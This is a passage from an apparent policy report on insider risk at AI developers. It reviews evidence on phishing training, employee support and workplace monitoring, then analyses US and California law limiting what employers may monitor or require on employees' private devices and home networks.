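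The same trial tested warnings above suspicious emails, which worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with a short warning clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning listed the reasons for suspicion, but its results did not differ from the short warning's by a statistically significant amount. But the company put these warnings on every fake email. A real filter misses some phishing and flags some harmless messages, so people may learn to ignore its warnings.

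*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a larger trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups. People in the control group who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got training. It was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email they had just clicked on.

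Over eight months, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt this, because people who finished the fixed pages didn't do better. That argument isn't decisive, since finishing a fixed page took a scroll and a click, while finishing the exercise required answering every question.

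The hospital's staff also take a security course once a year. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This could mean that the course doesn't help or that its benefit lasts, and the hospital didn't randomise the timing. A lasting benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that people forget most of what such courses teach within a few months.

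Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, report a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Of those who had watched training videos, with or without exercises, 10.5% clicked on a fake email, compared with 9.8% of those with no training. The title slightly overstates the result, because the untrained group had only 462 people, as regulations required the company to train nearly everyone. The margin of error is almost three percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in San Diego. Training may have helped against the hardest emails, but the evidence for this rests on a small number of untrained people.

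The newest large study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), analysed records from 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of fake emails between 2016 and 2020. Someone who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for someone who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seems to have made a further click more likely, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or encouraged people to report suspicious emails.

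Some results are more favourable. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, from a British research centre on security threats, reports that every approach it tested worked better than a control condition and that brief training after a simulation worked best. Mandatory training and punishment seemed unfair to people and made them more anxious. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain's group, also found small gains from training, but according to Ho and colleagues' summary, emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. The benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists.

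Claims of large improvements usually come from studies without an untrained comparison group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for example, compared a year of fake emails with a January baseline, used a new email each time and sent follow-up advice to everyone who clicked. In San Diego, the most tempting email drew about 17 times as many clicks as the least tempting one. If a programme's later emails happen to be easier to spot, the click rate will fall even if nobody has learned anything. A security team under pressure to show progress could also choose easier emails on purpose.

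### What this means for training about the home

All these trials measured clicks on work email. They did not test whether training makes people update a router, protect a private account or stop a teenager from installing a hacked game.

Training people to be suspicious of every message will probably work no better at home, where no security team filters the messages first. But many home-security tasks need doing only once. Automatic updates, once turned on, keep protecting an employee when she is tired, and a security key works even if she believes a fake login page is real. We therefore can't infer much from the poor results for phishing training about sessions in which somebody sits down with an employee to set up these protections.

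There is hardly any direct evidence on whether security training sessions reduce insider risk. *Cybersecurity Challenge Analysis of Work-from-Anywhere (WFA)* (2024), a survey of remote workers, found that about 40% had received no security training. It recommends teaching workers to set up a secure home network but did not test whether such training works.

An AI developer could run that test fairly cheaply. It could ask for volunteers and have an outside provider help a random half of them this month and the rest three months later. Just before helping the second group, the provider would count how many routers in each group install updates automatically and how many private email accounts have a security key. It would then give the employer two totals and no names. The test would measure whether people had taken these steps, which is easier than measuring whether the steps had stopped an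 attack.

Training may be more useful for getting people to report attacks. Lain and colleagues found that a large workforce with a reporting button could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes. In about half of the cases Rozema and Davis could compare, somebody at the company they studied reported the fake email before anyone clicked. Staff could report suspicious texts on their private phones in the same way, if they trust the people who receive the reports.

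### Do people who feel supported steal less?

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has argued for years that insider-risk programmes rely too much on rules, surveillance and punishment. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) recommend adding "positive incentives", such as fair pay, flexible hours and considerate managers. They focus on perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

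Researchers used public sources to score the attitudes of three disgruntled insiders who had deliberately caused harm. All three seemed to feel unsupported by their employer, while only one seemed to be on bad terms with colleagues. The researchers then surveyed 23 people who worked on insider threats, each at a different organisation. Respondents estimated how supported their organisation's staff felt and how often staff committed theft or sabotage by computer. Estimates of misbehaviour tended to be lower where estimates of support were higher, a statistically significant correlation.

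This doesn't show that support prevents theft. One person supplied both estimates for each organisation, so a specialist fed up with his employer might have underestimated its support and overestimated its thefts. A theft can also reduce support if the company responds by treating everyone as a suspect. Layoffs could both make staff feel unsupported and give some of them a reason to steal. Moore and colleagues say that they cannot generalise from their sample, and they leave the question of cause to later research. They also built a computer model in which greater satisfaction led to fewer incidents, but that effect was an assumption of the model, and proving it would take a trial.

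*Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, a later article about the same approach, calls the evidence "convincing". The article relies on the 2016 survey, a follow-up survey of practitioners and wider research on misconduct at work. The wider research finds, fairly consistently, that people who feel supported misbehave less. But it covers a lot of minor misconduct, such as taking long lunches, which is a poor model for selling a training method to a foreign state.

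Supporting staff can be justified without proof that it stops spies, because it makes people less likely to leave, so fewer of them take research insights to a competitor. A developer that wanted better evidence could introduce a benefit, such as confidential help with debt, in some offices before others. Thefts would be too rare to compare, but the developer could compare how quickly staff report lost phones and their own mistakes.

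### What monitoring does to everyone else

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, examine electronic monitoring at work. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined data from 70 groups of workers. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). Their performance was practically the same (−0.01), and they broke rules slightly more often (0.09). These correlations are small, since 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the differences in rule-breaking between workers.

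*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers have better attitudes when monitoring is more open and less invasive. The final version (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 94 groups, totalling about 23,500 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that monitoring raised stress whatever form it took.

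Many of these studies concern employers who count calls or keystrokes to make people work harder. An access log on a server that holds model weights is less intrusive and has a different purpose. Rule-breaking could also be a cause of monitoring rather than a result of it, since employers may watch more closely where staff already misbehave.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, but their results conflict. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues (2022) gave about 200 American workers a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under surveillance. That half cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners had installed software to spot theft in the sales records. Theft fell by about 22%, and sales rose. The owners did not choose restaurants at random,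 but they introduced the software at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those that did not yet.

A field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) suggests that support and monitoring affect each other. A call-centre company varied how closely it checked the successes its employees claimed. When the checks became looser, some employees cheated more, especially those who thought the company treated them badly. Many others did not change their behaviour.

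Together, these results support narrow checks on the employer's own records rather than making workers feel generally watched. Restaurant software compares sales that the till has to record anyway, and a developer does something similar when it logs who opens a secret training recipe. Monitoring employees' home computers is much closer to the monitoring that workers resent, and there is no good evidence that it reduces theft.

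The effect on trust is harder to measure. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* describes a follow-up survey in which insider-risk practitioners worried that heavy control would undermine trust and drive good people away. Their opinion is informed, and they have little professional reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

### What logs on work systems have caught

Google's network activity records revealed most of what Linwei Ding had taken, but only after someone searched them. Two other engineering cases were similar.

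General Electric found encrypted files on the work computer of Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer, and installed monitoring software on it. According to an FBI affidavit, in July 2018 the company saw him hide its data inside a picture of a sunset and email the picture to himself. Without the software, the email would have appeared to contain only an ordinary picture. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

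Also in 2018, Xiaolang Zhang told Apple he was leaving its self-driving car project, and his manager thought he was being evasive. Apple's security staff then checked his network activity and found a burst of searches and downloads in his last days. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets.

Monitoring helped in these cases. Supportive managers and security keys would probably not have stopped any of the three men, and the logs gave investigators evidence that held up in court. None of the companies needed to monitor a private device to notice the theft. Each also had a specific reason to look at one person. General Electric had found an encrypted file, Apple had noticed an odd resignation, and Google searched its older records after learning of a presentation in Beijing.

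Court cases do not show how many thieves the companies failed to detect with the same logs, or how many innocent employees they investigated. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they may never find the most capable insiders.

### Three people among 3,000

Behaviour analytics, which RAND recommends from ISL3, screens all employees. Even very accurate software will mostly flag innocent people if few employees are doing harm.

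Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff and three of them are secretly copying its research. Its monitoring software flags 90% of people who are doing harm and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 2.7 of the three thieves and about 60 innocent staff, so only about 4% of the people it flags will be thieves.

Such a flag still raises the chance that a particular employee is a thief from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23. That is a good reason to look at the work records behind the flag, but not to treat her as guilty. If the software produces 60 new false flags every month, the company will have to clear 720 innocent people a year.

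Suppose the company tries to improve detection by adding a second test based on employees' debts, foreign trips, new relationships and late-night internet use at home. Many honest people have debts or foreign partners, and the late-night internet use may be a flatmate's. Suppose, then, that this test flags half of the thieves and 10% of everyone else, and that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

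| What triggers an investigation | Thieves flagged, out of 3 | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work data | 2.7 | 60 | 4% |
| Either work data or private-life data | 2.85 | 354 | Under 1% |
| Only both together | 1.35 | 6 | 18% |
| Work data with a tenth of the false flags | 2.7 | 6 | 31% |

If either test is enough to start an investigation, the company investigates 294 more innocent people and catches, on average, 0.15 more thieves, which is almost 2,000 innocent people for each additional thief. If it requires both tests to flag someone, it investigates very few innocent people but misses more than half of the thieves. The real results would probably be worse, because the tests' mistakes are not independent. For example, an employee going through a divorce may log in at strange hours and also have money trouble, so both tests could flag her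 for the same innocent reason.

In principle, a statistician could improve predictions slightly by giving the private-life data a small weight. But she would need records of many confirmed insiders to set that weight, and an AI developer is unlikely to have more than a handful. Martin and Mercer say that practitioners are still struggling to find valid predictors of insider risk. Traits such as narcissism are associated with a slightly higher risk, but the association is far too weak to pick three people out of 3,000.

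The last row of the table shows that reducing false flags is a better way to improve the system. If the company flags only 0.2% of innocent staff instead of 2%, nearly a third of its flags will be right, and it won't need any private data. It could get closer to this by looking for specific acts on its own systems that few honest employees ever do, such as copying an entire code repository to an outside account. The same alert would catch an outsider who had stolen an employee's login, so more of the flags would be worth investigating than the calculation suggests.

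These figures assume three thieves, but no developer knows how many it has. If there were 30, about 31% of the original software's flags would be correct, and if there were none, every flag would be wrong.

### Which claims have been tested?

None of this research measures whether a programme prevents the theft of a research idea. The evidence for narrower claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
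|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing training prevents few clicks | Randomised trials at three employers | Field |
| Warnings on suspicious emails prevent many clicks | One large randomised trial | Field |
| Checking business records can reduce theft | Restaurants before and after new software | Field, but in a very different business |
| Work logs can expose a thief | Individual court cases | Field, with the failures missing |
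| Monitoring raises stress and does not improve work | Two meta-analyses | Surveys and experiments |
| Staff who feel supported do less harm | Correlations, including 23 specialists' estimates | Surveys |
| Teaching staff about home security makes homes safer | Recommendations | Expert opinion |
| Data on travel, relationships and private messages would reveal insiders | RAND's workshop and interviews | Expert opinion |

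## What may a US employer not read on a private device or home network?

An American employer generally may not capture an employee's private messages in transit, open her private accounts or get into her own devices without permission. Three federal laws, all passed by 1986, cover these acts. *Contextualizing BYOD Policies* (2018), a law-journal article, found no federal or state statute that directly addressed company policies on private devices. Judges have had to apply old definitions to new devices, which has left some odd gaps. California's laws close several of these gaps, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

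### Messages in transit

Section 2511 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the Wiretap Act, makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a call, conversation or electronic message, or to get someone else to do it. An employer therefore can't avoid the law by hiring a vendor. Intercepting a message means acquiring its contents with a device. The contents include the text of an email but not the time it was sent.

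Under federal law, interception is lawful if one party to the communication agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An employee can therefore let her employer record her own calls without the other person's consent. Narrower exceptions cover service providers and businesses that listen to work calls on their own phone lines.

An offender can go to prison for up to five years, and an organisation can be fined up to $500,000, according to *Privacy*, the Congressional Research Service's overview of the federal law. Victims can sue for their losses and the offender's profits. A court can instead award $100 for each day of the violation or a total of $10,000, whichever is more.

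In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), the owners of an Arkansas liquor store suspected that an employee had been involved in a burglary, so they taped about 22 hours of her phone calls. They had warned her that they might monitor calls, but a federal appeals court held that the warning did not amount to her consent. The court accepted that they had a business reason to listen, but not to hours of personal conversation. The owners had to pay $40,000, half of it to the man she had been talking to.

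Most courts say that an interception has to happen while the message is being delivered. An app that copies each message as it arrives on a private phone would probably qualify. Logging in to the account an hour later is not interception, and a different law applies.

### Messages in an account

Section 2701 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the core of the Stored Communications Act, forbids people to access a service such as Gmail without authorisation and obtain messages held there in "electronic storage". The provider can authorise access, and users can authorise access to their own messages. A company that runs its own mail server is the provider of its employees' work accounts, so it has much more freedom to read messages in them.

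Sandi Lazette returned her company BlackBerry when she left Verizon in 2010. Verizon had let her use it for private email, and she believed she had removed her Gmail account from it. According to her complaint, her former supervisor then read 48,000 of her emails over 18 months, including messages about her health, money and family. In *Lazette v. Kulmatycki* (2013), Judge Carr assumed for the time being that these allegations were true and let most of her lawsuit continue.

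Verizon and the supervisor argued that he was entitled to use a phone the company owned. Carr replied that the emails were on Google's server, and that Verizon's ownership of the phone did not give the supervisor permission to enter her account. They also argued that she had consented by leaving the account connected. Carr rejected this because carelessly leaving it connected did not mean she approved of his entering it. Verizon remained a defendant because the supervisor had been acting within his job.

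Lazette won only in part. Carr ruled before any trial, and he applied the Stored Communications Act only to emails that the supervisor had opened before Lazette did. In his view, a message that its recipient has opened and left in the account is no longer in the "electronic storage" that the Act protects. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had decided in 2004 that it makes no difference whether the recipient has opened a message.

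Another employer used a former employee's returned phone to read Gmail messages she had already opened. A federal court in Maryland let her claim proceed, according to the National Law Review's *Review of Previously Opened Email May Violate Stored Communications Act*. The law firm Mintz (2017) noted that she would still have to prove that the messages were unopened or stored as a backup. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland took the broader view in a different case, *Hately v. Watts*. Even so, an employer would be unwise to rely on the narrow view, because Carr also let Lazette sue for invasion of privacy under Ohio law.

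In *Pure Power Boot Camp*, a New York gym's access to a former instructor's private email was unlawful, even though the emails showed that he had been setting up a rival gym while still working for the first one. The instructor, Alex Fell, had once opened his Hotmail account on a gym computer, which saved his password. After the gym fired him, people associated with the gym used the password to read his mail. They found his Gmail password there and guessed the password for his new business account. They also found a login for an account belonging to his girlfriend, who had been a customer of the gym but never an employee. They took 546 emails in all.

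Judge Katz (2008), in *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, compared the saved password to a house key left on the front desk, which does not give whoever finds it permission to search the house. According to K&L Gates' *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), the gym could use the emails only to challenge what witnesses said.

The financial penalty was small. In a second ruling, Katz (2010) counted one violation for each of the four accounts, at $1,000 per violation, and rejected the argument that each email was a separate violation. Federal courts disagree about whether victims who have lost no money can claim the $1,000 minimum. *You'll get a workout reading this opinion* (Tushnet, 2011) reports that the court found a gym employee and a friend of the owner had opened the accounts without being told to, so they owed the $4,000 and the gym owed nothing.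 Fell had to repay about $40,000 of his salary for disloyalty and pay the same amount in punitive damages. For an AI developer in the same position, being unable to use the emails in court could matter more than the $4,000.

### Files on a private phone

Neither of these laws gives much protection to photographs or old messages stored on a phone. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) offers some, because it forbids obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer. A phone connected to the internet counts as a computer under the Act.

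In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access under the CFAA. A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

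How an employee connects her phone to work therefore matters more. If she adds a work profile, her private photographs stay outside the part of the phone her employer is authorised to access, and an administrator who found a way to reach them would probably violate the CFAA. If she gives the employer full access to the phone, an administrator who looks through her photographs out of curiosity may not violate it, even if company policy forbids this.

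The federal laws may do little to help someone whose phone an employer has erased, as Saman Rajaee's case shows. He sold houses for a Texas builder that expected its staff to use their own phones for work. When he gave two weeks' notice, the company dismissed him at once and remotely wiped his iPhone. Courthouse News reported that he lost family photographs, videos and more than 600 business contacts. The company had no policy on private phones, according to Technology Law Source's *Texas Federal Court Decision Illustrates Need for BYOD Policies* (2014).

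Rajaee lost on both federal claims. The judge held that data a person keeps on his own phone is not in "electronic storage" under the Stored Communications Act. The CFAA claim required a loss of at least $5,000, counting only costs such as investigating the damage, restoring data or dealing with an interruption of service. Rajaee valued what he had lost at more than $100,000 but had no evidence of such costs. The CFAA claim might have gone differently if he had paid a data-recovery firm $6,000.

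The ruling did not establish that employers may erase private phones. The judge left Rajaee free to bring his other claims, including theft and negligence, in a state court. Two months earlier, a New York judge had also dismissed the claim under the Stored Communications Act in a similar case, *Advanstar Communications Inc. v Pollard* (Oing, 2014), but let the employee continue with claims that the company had interfered with his property. The parties still disagreed about what the employee had lost, because his computer held a backup of the phone from the month before, with 319 photographs and about 17,000 text messages.

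### Private email on a work laptop

Even on a laptop that an employer owns, its freedom to search has limits when the machine holds traces of a private account.

Marina Stengart, a nursing manager in New Jersey, used her work laptop to email her lawyer through a private Yahoo account, and later sued her employer. The company copied the laptop's disk to preserve evidence and found the emails in temporary files that the browser had saved automatically, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Employer May Not Access Employee's Emails to Her Attorney* (2010). The company's policy allowed occasional personal email and claimed a right to access everything on its systems, but did not mention private webmail accounts.

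New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that Stengart could reasonably expect those emails to stay private. The ABA Journal reported that the court also found the employer's law firm had broken ethics rules by reading them and failing to tell her lawyers promptly. According to Gordon, Savage and Sanlate, the court also said that even a clear policy could not entitle the company to read an employee's emails to her lawyer.

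The court was protecting the confidentiality between lawyers and clients, so *Stengart* is less relevant to an email to a friend or a recruiter. It also binds only courts in New Jersey. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court ruled against an employee who had emailed her lawyer from her work account after her employer warned that such messages were not private. The court compared this to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open.

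### California's stricter rules

Section 631 of California's penal code forbids reading messages in transit without the consent of every party, and section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without the same consent. A conversation is confidential if someone in it reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. If an engineer in San Francisco lets her employer record her video calls at home, the employer therefore still needs the consent of everyone else on any confidential call.

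An employer can't necessarily avoid these rules by recording from another state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied them to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients, even though Georgia required only one party's consent.

California's computer-access law, section 502 of the penal code, protects an employee's phone as well as a company's computers. Businesses often think of it as protection against intruders, and the law firm Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* presents it that way. The law forbids people to access a computer and then copy, use or delete data without permission, and the owner can sue over a loss of any size, so Rajaee would have had a better claim in California.

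California's constitution has listed privacy among people's basic rights since 1972, and in 1994 the state's Supreme Court held that private organisations must respect it too. An employee who sues has to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the invasion was serious. The employer can then try to justify the invasion, and she can respond that it had a less intrusive option.

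In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had hidden a camera in an office because somebody was using a computer there to view pornography at night. The camera never recorded the two women who worked in the office by day. The California Supreme Court agreed that the home had intruded on the women's privacy, but ruled for the home because it had watched one place, at limited times, for a specific reason. An employer that recorded a household's internet traffic around the clock would find it hard to defend itself on the same grounds.

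| Law | What it protects | Whose permission counts | What a victim can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | Contents of calls and messages in transit | Any one party | Losses and the offender's profits, or up to $10,000 or $100 a day, whichever is more |
| Stored Communications Act | Messages held by a provider | The provider, or a user for her own messages | At least $1,000, though some courts require a financial loss first |
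| CFAA | Computers and the data on them | Whoever controls access, usually the owner | Certain costs, usually only if they reach $5,000 |
| California penal code, sections 631 and 632 | Messages in transit and confidential conversations | Every party | $5,000 per violation or three times the loss, whichever is more |
| California penal code, section 502 | Data on computers and networks | The owner | Losses of any size, and sometimes punitive damages |
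| California constitution | Privacy in general | The person affected | Mainly a court order to stop |

### What a signed policy covers

An employee who signs a monitoring policy can lose much of her privacy on employer-owned equipment, even at home. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a California company had given an executive computers for his office and home, and he had signed a policy that let the company monitor both. After dismissing him, the company wanted the home computer as evidence, and he objected that his family had used it. The court ruled that he could not expect privacy on the computer after signing the policy, though the trial judge could still limit what the company saw of his personal information.

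Courts tend to read these policies closely. Under the gym's handbook, staff had no privacy in anything stored on or sent through its system, including "personal e-mail accounts on Company equipment". Katz held that the policy covered only the gym's own equipment, not accounts on servers run by Microsoft or Google. He also saw no evidence that the gym had clearly communicated the policy or enforced it consistently.

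The amount of monitoring matters too. Carr wrote that even if Lazette had known someone might look at her email, this would not have allowed her supervisor to read all of it: "Random monitoring is one thing; reading everything is another." A policy that says the company "may monitor devices used for work" is therefore weak support for reading private messages on an employee's phone. A better policy would name the device and the data, state who can read the data and how long the company keeps it, and explain how to withdraw consent.

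American courts seldom reject consent just because an employee had to sign to keep her job, though they may do so when the waiver is very broad. Katz cited a case in which New York racetrack workers could get a licence only by giving up any right to object to future searches. A federal appeals court held that this was not valid consent to search their dormitory rooms, because nothing showed that the workers knew they could refuse. State officials carried out those searches, and the US Constitution's limits on searches don't apply to private employers. But Katz used the same reasoning against the gym, because Fell had never had a chance to refuse and could not have known how much of his email the gym would search.

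### Why an employee cannot sign for her household

Only a party to a communication can consent to its interception. If an engineer's husband emails her, federal law lets her consent to her employer reading that email. She can't consent for an email he sends to his doctor, because she is not a party to it. In California, her employer would also need his consent to intercept what he writes to her.

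Sharing a computer changes little. Katz described a Michigan case in which a husband put a keystroke logger on a computer he shared with his wife, learned her Yahoo password and read her email. The court refused to dismiss her claim under the Stored Communications Act. If a husband can't use a shared computer to enter his wife's account, a form he signed can hardly give an employer the right to do so.

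Parents have more authority over young children. Some courts let a parent consent to recording a child's conversations if the parent reasonably believes it is in the child's interest, for example because someone is abusing the child. But an employer monitors to protect its training methods, and a parent who signs its consent form to keep her job may not be thinking mainly of the child. A developer that relied on such a signature would take a considerable risk.

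### A router that records everything

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco asks an engineer to install security software on her family's router. She lives with her husband, their 16-year-old daughter and a lodger. The software copies all traffic through the router and sends it to the employer, which keeps it for 30 days. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the engineer also installs a certificate on the family's computers to let the software decrypt their traffic. The lodger's laptop doesn't have the certificate. The engineer signs a consent form, but nobody tells the rest of the household about the monitoring.

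| What the software copies | Federal wiretap law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's message to a former colleague | Her consent is enough | The colleague must consent as well |
| The husband's message to his doctor | Neither of them consented, so this is probably unlawful | Unlawful for the same reason, and probably a serious invasion of privacy |
| The daughter's chat with a friend | Neither of them consented, and her mother's signature probably isn't enough | The friend must consent as well |
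| The name of a union's website that the lodger visits | Probably not "contents", so the Wiretap Act may not apply | May violate the state's law on recording addresses, and perhaps his right to privacy |

The law in the last row originally covered pen registers, devices that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone. Federal and California law now also cover software that collects information about where messages are sent. Individuals can't sue under the federal law, but since 2023 many have sued under California's, mostly over website tracking. Courts have disagreed about how broadly California's law applies.

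The Stored Communications Act probably doesn't cover traffic that the employer copies in transit, but it would apply if a security officer found the husband's email password in the recording and used it to log in. Under the CFAA, the engineer can permit her employer to access her own router but not the lodger's laptop, so the employer would need the lodger's permission to install its certificate there.

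Using the home Wi-Fi would not count as consent from people who did not know about the recording. A clear notice on joining the network might establish the lodger's consent under federal law, but California also requires the consent of the people he writes to, which the notice would not provide.

If a court awarded the husband, the daughter and the lodger $10,000 each under the Wiretap Act, the employer would owe $30,000 for this home and $6 million for 200 similar homes, though a judge could award less. These totals exclude any claims under California law or from people outside those homes.

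### Blocking without recording

The developer can remove most of this risk by changing what the software does. It should remove the certificate, so that the software can't read anyone's pages or messages, and stop copying traffic. The software can then run on the router as a DNS filter, using a list of known malicious sites that it downloads every few hours. It keeps no record of what it blocks or allows and sends nothing to the employer. Unlike a filter run by an outside service, it doesn't need to send the household's lookups to anyone to check them.

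With this design, the employer receives none of the four items in the table. The Wiretap Act is unlikely to apply because nobody acquires the contents of a message. The Stored Communications Act doesn't apply because nobody enters an account.

Some legal risk remains in California. The state's definition of a pen register covers software that "records or decodes" addressing information, and a filter has to read a site's name to block the site, even if it deletes the name immediately. Section 502 also forbids disrupting someone's use of a computer network without permission, and a filter will sometimes block a harmless site by mistake. Before the filter is installed, the employer should therefore have the engineer ask every adult in the home for permission and tell the daughter about it. The employer should also give the household a switch to turn the filter off.

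The developer should also choose software that has no recording function, not software with that function switched off. In lawsuits over website monitoring, some federal judges in California have asked whether a vendor was able to use the messages for its own purposes, not just whether it did. The vendor or a future security chief could turn a disabled recording function back on, and the family would have no easy way to notice.

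## What may a US employer require of employees at home?

Most US employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time and for almost any reason. An employer can therefore set nearly any condition that no law forbids, including conditions on how people work at home. Federal wage and labour laws rule out some conditions, and laws in some states, strictest in California, rule out more. The limits on interception also apply, so even if an employer may dismiss an engineer for refusing to install software, it may not use that software to read her husband's messages.

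### Private accounts

Since 2013, section 980 of California's Labor Code has forbidden employers to require or request that employees disclose the password to their "personal social media", open such an account in the employer's presence, or hand over its contents. Employers also may not punish anyone for refusing. The law defines social media broadly, to include email, text messages, photographs and online accounts in general.

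The law has two main exceptions. An employer may ask for the password to a device it issued. It may also ask for private content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, but may use it only for that investigation. The second exception doesn't mention passwords.

Because section 980 covers requests, it can apply even when an employer only wants to help. Suppose a security officer asks an engineer to open her private Gmail account on a video call so that he can show her how to add a security key. Read literally, the law forbids that request. The employer could instead send written instructions or pay an outside helper whom staff contact themselves. It shouldn't ask for proof that anyone followed the advice.

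New York has had a similar law since March 2024, with an exception that employees could easily miss. The law doesn't stop an employer from accessing a device it pays for, even in part, if the employee agreed to that access as a condition of the payment. A phone allowance could therefore come with a right to access the phone, though not the private accounts on it. A developer that doesn't want this right should say so in its allowance policy.

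### Who pays for phones and training

Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary work expenses. *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service* (2014) concerned customer service managers at a food-delivery company who used their own phones for work calls. A state appeals court ruled that an employer that requires employees to use their own phones for work calls must pay a reasonable share of the phone bill, even if the employee has an unlimited plan or a relative pays for it. Otherwise the employer would be passing its operating costs on to its employees. The court did not say what share is reasonable.

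A developer that makes staff receive login codes on their own phones probably owes them a share of the phone bill too. If an engineer pays $60 a month and a fair share is a quarter, that comes to $180 a year. A security key costs perhaps $30 once and removes the need for a phone at login. Under the same rule, a developer can't require a better home router without paying for it. Employees can't waive their right to reimbursement. Most states have no such rule, and federal law generally requires reimbursement only when work expenses push someone's pay below the legal minimum.

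Employers may also have to pay wages for compulsory training. Under federal rules, training can be unpaid only if it takes place outside normal hours, is voluntary, is not directly related to the job, and involves no other work. Attendance isn't voluntary if staff believe that staying away would harm their position. These rules make little difference to most AI researchers, whose salaries cover all their hours, but developers also employ receptionists, guards and technicians by the hour. A compulsory 40-minute session on home security for 300 people earning $30 an hour would cost $6,000 in wages.

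California's Supreme Court ruled in *Troester v. Starbucks* (2018) that employers must pay hourly staff for tasks they regularly do after clocking out, even if the tasks take only a few minutes. A nightly check of a private laptop could be such a task.

### What people do in their own time

Section 201-d of New York's Labor Law forbids employers to punish staff for lawful political or recreational activities outside working hours, off the employer's premises and without its equipment. Recreation includes games, hobbies, reading and watching films. The law doesn't protect activities that create a material conflict of interest related to the employer's trade secrets or other business interests. An AI developer could probably object to an engineer's hobby project that used its training methods, but would have trouble objecting to her joining a chess club.

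New York's courts have mostly held that dating is not a "recreational activity" under section 201-d of the state's Labor Law. The section may therefore offer employees little defence against the requirement in RAND's fourth security level that some staff report relationships that could expose them to coercion.

Sections 96(k) and 98.6 of California's Labor Code refer to lawful conduct away from work, but appeals courts have held that they create no general right to engage in it. An employee must rely on a right that another law gives her. Sections 1101 and 1102 provide one by forbidding employers to control employees' political activities. A developer that banned a political party's app from employees' private phones would clearly risk violating these sections.

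### Telling people about monitoring

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require private employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. None of the three laws limits how much monitoring an employer does.

| State | What the employer must do | Whether it applies at home | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Give written notice on hiring, get the employee's acknowledgement and post the notice | Probably, as it covers calls, email and internet use on any device | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
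| Connecticut | Give prior written notice to affected staff and post it | Doubtful, as it defines monitoring as collecting information on the employer's premises | The same amounts |
| Delaware | Give notice every day that staff use the employer's email or internet, or once if they acknowledge it | Probably, as it isn't limited to the premises | $100 per violation |

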